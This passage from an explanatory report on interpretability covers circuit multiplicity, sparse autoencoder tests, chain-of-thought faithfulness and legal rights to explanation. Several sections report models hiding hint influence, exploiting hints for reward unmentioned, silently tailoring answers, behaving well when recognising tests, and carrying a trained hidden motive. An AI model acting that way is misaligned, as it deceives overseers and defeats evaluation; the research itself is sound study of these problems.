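Both readings fit every row of the table, but they assign the neurons opposite roles. We can decide between them by patching. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but set q to 1.5, its normal value on (1, 1). In both readings, q is now on and p is off, so reading A predicts an output of 0 and reading B predicts 1. The network outputs 3 × 0 − 4 × 1.5 = −6. If we count anything below 0.5 as 0, reading A is right, and it also passes every other test of this kind.

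### Every explanation of a small network

In networks that learn XOR by training, patching often fails to rule out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search for all the explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, as we did with p and q. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

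Running a circuit by itself tests fidelity, because it compares only outputs. This test therefore has the same weakness as a fidelity test of a surrogate, even though the circuit is part of the real network.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using patching to look for neurons that carried its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms, but both matched the network with a perfect score, in a total of 159 different ways.

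Some of these explanations conflict less than one would think from the numbers, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. If a network computes "both inputs are 1" in one layer and copies the result to the next, either layer could pass the test, and both answers would be partly right. Explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same network are harder to reconcile.

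The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers increased each layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

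These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments either.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict the effect of a change to the network could accept any explanation that predicts it correctly. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model calculates a forbidden quantity has a harder problem, because one valid explanation might include that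 quantity and another might not.

### Explaining an approximation

For XOR, researchers could study the network's own neurons. In a large language model, they often study a sparse autoencoder or a replacement model instead, and the explanation leaves out whatever these approximations fail to reproduce (the error term).

A small error doesn't show that the internal features are right, either. In the earlier example with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder reconstructed the activations (1.4, 1.4) from the third pattern alone. If the model was representing the first two concepts together, the third pattern would be the wrong concept, even though the reconstruction had no error.

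Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this failure in artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 patterns. When all the patterns were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the patterns (one design found 3). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the patterns.

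In a more realistic version, some patterns were much rarer than others. All four designs then reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the patterns and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Nobody knows the true patterns in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues checked whether ordinary autoencoders did better than ones trained with some parts fixed at random. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The test is much like randomising a network to test its heat maps.

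One of these baselines kept every pattern close to a random starting point. On a test of how well short descriptions of the internal features predict when those features are active, it scored 0.88 and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90. It did at least as well as the ordinary autoencoder at editing facts. Such an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken in Paris stays French.

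The result is less damaging than it sounds, because this baseline could still learn a lot. Each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could change. With completely random patterns, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Training therefore improves the patterns, but the improvement barely shows on some popular tests. Completely random patterns matched trained ones, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single internal feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a text. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

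Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They didn't test transcoders, the related method behind Anthropic's analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Madsen and colleagues similarly worry that an internal feature may help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. This is one reason they built named concepts into Steerling during training.

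Newer methods are also approximate. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses one averaged linear formula per layer to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. According to the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, an improved version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, partly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readouts and filters out spurious words.

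### Would two analysts agree?

Even without an autoencoder, an analyst has to make many choices when looking for a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the resulting circuit depends on those choices. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben arrived, and Ben gave the keys to", where the correct next word is "Anna".

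Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. It covered seven kinds of choice, including the method of ablation, the measure of performance and the rule for setting circuit size, and every option came from published software. The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings, but one search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the chosen standard. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the computation was spread.

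Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and was widely distributed. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that it depended mainly on late layers and involved few components. Two auditors who reported these statements about the same model would have contradicted each other.

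Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Mahale therefore also compared circuits only with others of the same size, and repeated the analysis with random circuits.

| Basis of comparison | Disagreement between discovered circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
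|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statements about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, the discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones, so they do contain information about the model. They look worse than random circuits in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. Two analysts would still disagree about the layers more than a quarter of the time. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of performance reduced overall disagreement more than fixing any of the other six choices, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

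This is the same kind of fault as a SHAP ranking that changes with the background data. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale plans to replicate it on a second model.

### Different circuits for the same job

Two circuits could have different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C".

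Researchers extracted 75 circuits using the same task and search method while varying how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits from equally common words shared an average of only 38.5% of their combined connections. For circuits from words of different frequency, the average was 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself, which gives a different circuit each time.

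These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also added the connections found for only one type of word to a core found for every type. Accuracy on the other types improved 81–97% as much as accuracy on that type. If the extra connections had carried out a special computation for rare words, for example, they should have helped mainly with rare words.

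The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Mahale concluded that the circuits in the GPT-2 study weren't interchangeable in the same way. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is what we would expect if each circuit was right on 72% of examples and their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

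The studies may be compatible, because they compared different kinds of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method widely, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the size of the circuit. Circuits at the low end may hardly do the task, in which case they're poor evidence of how the model does it. A single list of connections probably shouldn't count as the explanation, but repeated searches with one good method may give consistent results about what the connections do.

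### From "Scar" to "Simba"

To test a group of 18 neurons in the model Qwen3-32B, the interpretability company Goodfire gave the model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar", but it answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed those neurons. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz gave three smaller models the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in each model and replaced their values with the ones they had for the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" All three models then preferred "Simba".

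Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. The full group was enough to change the answer, but not all twelve neurons were necessary.

Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Of the questions where the full group changed the answer, this was true of 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. It happened more often when the model had been less sure of the original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

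A separate experiment shows how an ablation can mislead. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so zero was abnormal for them, and they probably carried no information about any particular city.

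The *Lion King* neurons did better on this kind of check. The same group had much less effect on other two-step questions, so it wasn't just a general-purpose part of the model. But values from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answers considerably, which means part of the effect was disruption rather than a specific push towards "Simba".

These models are all small, and the results depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. But similar results exist for larger groups of connections. Yavuz cites a 2026 study of large language models that found very different circuits for the same task, including one in which no single connection was essential.

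### What interventions on the internals add

Process analyses share several faults with reconstructed explanations. More than one analysis can fit the evidence, the result can depend on settings that the reader never sees, and a test can push the model into a state it would not normally reach. An analysis that relies on an autoencoder also has the same fidelity problem as a surrogate model.

But changing a network's internals can rule out explanations that queries cannot. The XOR network would give the same four answers whichever reading was correct, but one patch ruled out reading B. In Yavuz's two-step questions, replacing 12 random neurons never changed an answer in 32 attempts, so the choice of neurons matters, even though several different groups work.

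An intervention often shows less than researchers claim. When the engineer disabled a component of the loan network and the refusal became an approval, this showed that the component affected the decision on that application, but not that it was the only component carrying the debt-to-income ratio. If the network had a backup, disabling either component alone might have changed nothing, and the engineer could have wrongly concluded that the ratio didn't matter. Testing components together, and with values from other real applications, makes both mistakes less likely.

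### Should researchers still aim for a complete account?

A complete account of a network is no longer the main goal of some leading research groups. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work by measurable safety tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which describes the team's new approach, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and developing something more complex only if those fail.

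In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For much of that time, it tried to improve scores for reconstruction and readability without learning whether the method was useful. When the team switched to practical tasks, it found that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

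The Anthropic study that influenced Nanda also used a simple method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could evaluate it properly without needing to know how it recognised tests. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

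Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

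Others argue for continuing basic research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict this before they had a theory. The argument is a fair warning against judging all research by short-term tasks, but it applies to almost any basic research, so it doesn't show that complete explanations of neural networks are achievable.

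Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points to practical successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers design better language models of another type. These examples show that studying a model's internals can be useful, but neither required a complete or unique explanation.

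The better argument for a complete account is that researchers can't use a partial one to rule out a problem. If they find a group of neurons that makes a model deceive people, they have learned something useful, but if they don't find one, it may still exist. Nanda considers proving that a model contains no deception too narrow a goal for the field. Such a proof would also require more than an account that passes today's tests, since even a network with six hidden neurons can have thousands of accounts that pass.

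## Can a language model report how it reached its answer?

A language model can write an explanation for any answer it gives, but ordinary training doesn't check the explanation against the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can therefore expect the explanation to be plausible, but they have to test separately whether it describes that computation correctly.

### Before or after the answer

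Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to grant a loan, the model answers "refuse", and an employee then asks why. The model gives its explanation after the decision, so the explanation can't have affected it. The model can draw on internal values from its earlier computation, but it can also read the application and think of a good reason for a refusal, as an outsider would. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this kind of explanation when it claimed to have carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59.

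A chain of thought is text that a model writes before it answers. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, but it doesn't always. In 2023, Lanham and co-authors cut short the chains of thought of Claude models or inserted mistakes into them. If an answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that half. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the effect of these changes on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

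Either kind of text may be a plausible reconstruction, because training doesn't reward the model for matching the text to its computation. A model first learns to predict human writing, which teaches it what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like. Later training rewards responses that people like and answers that are correct, so a chain of thought that leads to the right answer is rewarded whether or not it mentions everything that influenced the model.

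People can also give sincere reasons that are wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a 2005 experiment in which participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choices. To detect a language model's wrong explanations in the same way, researchers need to know something that influenced its answer.

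### The hint test

The easiest way to know about an influence is to plant it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "an expert thinks the answer is A".
3. If the answer changes to A, check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, it scores 25%. A careful study has to allow for switches that happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The test also covers only the hint's influence. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may misdescribe everything else that affected the answer, so the test is better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

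In 2023, Turpin and co-authors added cues to the prompts they gave language models. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority, or included sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards those the cues suggested, but their explanations didn't mention the cues.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mention hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly and then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2%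 of the time.

Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

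The studies that reported 25% and 89.9% used different models, and the result also depends on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement, so the rise doesn't measure a year's progress. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites shifts of up to 30 points from the choice of classifier alone.

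Users may also see less than the researchers do. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may just leave more out because they are shorter. In either case, a user who sees only the answer gets an incomplete account.

### Influences that arrive by other routes

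A model used as an assistant reads emails, notes and search results, any of which can influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model learns whether the user is liberal or conservative. Either a summary states this directly, or the model has to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The information arrives in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

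This test is stricter than the usual one, because the chain of thought has to record a decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference. Merely mentioning the preference isn't enough. If a share F of answers follow the preference, and a share V of those come with such a record, then the share that follow it without a record is

F × (1 − V).

For example, if F is 50% and V is 60%, the model silently adapts 20% of its answers. To exclude answers that would have matched the preference anyway, the researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

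All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool result rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference rather than being told it. They adapted without recording it 3 to 21 percentage points more often for tool results than for user messages. The models could generally identify the preference when asked, and they still recorded the decision less often for inferred preferences than for stated ones when they rated the cues as about equally clear.

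Asking the models to state how each source had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adapted to user messages without saying so.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for adapted answers. With the chain of thought available, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the chain of thought, its score fell by at most 0.019. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer therefore helped little in detecting this kind of influence.

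### When the task requires written reasoning

There is a good argument that chains of thought are more trustworthy on hard tasks. A transformer produces each word or word fragment by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text the model generates, which is fed back in as input. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass must therefore go through the text.

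In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest series of operations a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen simultaneously count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one for a pair of simultaneous additions and one to combine their results. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. If a task needs more successive steps than that, the model can't complete it without writing out intermediate steps. Planning may be such a task, because complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems can't be solved in few steps, however many operations run simultaneously.

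The argument gives no reason to trust the chains of thought in the hint test, because a model can copy a hinted answer in very few steps without writing about the hint. Even for a long calculation, the argument shows only that some necessary information passes through the text. The text may still omit influences or mean something other than what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves warn that chains of thought may become harder to read if companies greatly increase the training that rewards solving difficult problems.

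Some proposed models would feed their internal states back in place of words, allowing far longer unwritten calculations. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a similar measure has grown only slowly in open-weight models in recent years, so the argument still applies to those models. The researchers want developers to report this measure for each model.

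Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internals. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace the circuits behind a few informative words in each sentence of the reasoning. They measure how much the relations between these circuits differ from those between the sentences. Their method detected unfaithful reasoning better than earlier methods on four datasets. But it traces the circuits in a replacement model, so it has the weaknesses of a surrogate.

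### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful reports, researchers can add training that does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in November 2025, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a given internal feature?
- How would the output change if an internal value came from another prompt? For example, the prompt "Paris is the capital of" might receive a value from "Rome is the capital of".
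- Would removing a hint from a multiple-choice question change the answer, and to what?

The researchers could check the second and third kinds of report by running the experiment. They compared the new descriptions of internal features with existing ones. They also had a program predict from each description when the feature would be active, and compared those predictions with the feature's real activity.

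The table shows how often reports about Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were exactly right. A copy of Qwen3-8B with extra training produced the reports, while the original stayed fixed.

| Report | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an internal value | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

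Training made the largest difference. The untrained model predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half. After training, Qwen also described itself better than Llama described Qwen.

This advantage doesn't seem to require the explainer to be the same model as the one it describes. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the existing descriptions, and Qwen scored 70.3. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. A much larger Llama model did worse than all three 8B Llama models. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble those of the model it describes.

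The copy of Qwen may also have answered the hint questions simply by working out its own answer without the hint, which would usually match the original model's. That would make it a good source of counterfactual explanations, but it wouldn't show that the copy could observe the steps of its computation. About one in six of its hint reports was still wrong, which is one reason to follow the researchers' advice and check such reports by other methods when the stakes are high.

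### Turning an internal state into words

Li and colleagues could train only on questions whose answers they already had. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduces a method without this restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues give the technical details in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

The researchers take an activation h, here the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one word and one layer. They insert it into a copy of the model, called the verbaliser, at a place where the copy would normally receive a word. The verbaliser writes a few short passages describing the activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ. The rebuilding error is

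‖h − ĥ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make it small. By the end, the error was 20–40% of what one would get by always guessing the average activation.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved. So the researchers started by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from that style. Opus had seen only the text and was told to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so the verbaliser began by imitating plausible reconstructions of a model's thinking.

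### Why good rebuilding doesn't make every sentence true

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the text concerns Korean history, and the second distinguishes one king from another. If the true activation is (10, 1) and the average activation is (0, 0), guessing the average gives a squared error of 10² + 1² = 101.

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Error | Share of 101 removed |
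|---|---|---|---|
| Korean history, the right king | (10, 1) | 0 | 100% |
| Korean history, no king named | (10, 0) | 1 | 99% |
| Korean history, the wrong king | (10, −1) | 4 | 96% |

The false description still scores 96%, because the topic accounts for nearly all of the activation. If the activation held no information about the king, the reconstructor could learn to ignore names, and a false name would not lower the score.

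The real method makes errors like this. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text referred to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby words. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but only on average, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true.

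These claims were all about the input, so anyone can check them by reading it. Šekrst and Geld are more worried about claims about the model's reasoning. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the right activation. The second could then be replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

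A result from a closely related method supports the distinction between identifying a state and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the rebuilding worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

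Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the explanations from a published natural language autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing a claim with a false alternative detectably changed the rebuilt activation for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed most topics that the activations did contain. Rebuilding still worked when the text was paraphrased but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relied on the text's general subject.

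In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information, as if "silver" had come to mean gold. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude's descriptions, which worked nearly as well after translation into French.

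The evidence also conflicts on whether more training helps. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, but Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased during standard training. That study used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, which may explain the difference.

### Checking the descriptions

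Anthropic recommends treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and some have passed independent tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

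In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

It is much harder to check whether a model privately believes that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated this belief on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations on its website. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

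Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by testing models they have trained to hide something specific. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, then asked an AI auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time without natural language autoencoders and only 12–15% of the time with them.

In a November study, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) return to the hint test to check whether the method's descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. Performance on this and their other tests improved early in training, but longer training made it worse on some of them. They reduced false claims and improved results by changing the method, partly by letting it use activations from several layers and words at once.

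## Does the law require the actual reasons?

US credit law and EU data protection law both require accurate reasons for a decision, but not an account of every step in the calculation. The EU AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation, in vaguer terms. None of these laws mentions SHAP or any other method, so whether a reconstructed explanation complies depends on which parts of it are accurate.

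### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK couldn't afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit, so it couldn't explain the refusal. The firm declined to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

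The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it does. A company must explain to the person "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

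A company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't argue that its system is too complex to explain. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

This suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it fits awkwardly with the words "actually applied". In the debt-to-income example, the bank could truthfully say that it would have approved the application if the debts had been £9,000, without revealing the ratio. The court left the Austrian judges to decide what was enough for CK, so a counterfactual may not always satisfy the GDPR.

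An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula and the value the firm had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over a year, to check that the explanation was accurate. The CJEU didn't require all this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

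This procedure lets someone other than the company compare the explanation with the real system. The court also held that, if the real assessment differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain both the difference and how the real assessment reached its result.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page has the current text. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

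Article 86 can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Recital 171, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output. But Article 86 itself doesn't contain the words "actually applied", and it concerns the system's role in the decision more than how the system calculated its output. A court might therefore accept a less exact reason than the GDPR requires. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will usually govern a fully automated refusal.

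Developers of high-risk systems must also write technical documentation for regulators and certifying bodies, not for refused applicants. Annex IV of the Act, as quoted by Mahale, requires this documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A developer might want to use circuits as evidence of this logic, but Mahale's circuits for GPT-2 supported contradictory statements, depending on the settings.

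The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the Act in July 2026. It lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, provide the documentation on a simplified form. It also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
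| Classification and documentation of systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and documentation of systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment leaves unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The article is already in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

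Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old credit model unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

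When a US lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to a written statement of specific reasons. One purpose is to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they will have to explain themselves. Another is to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances of getting credit.

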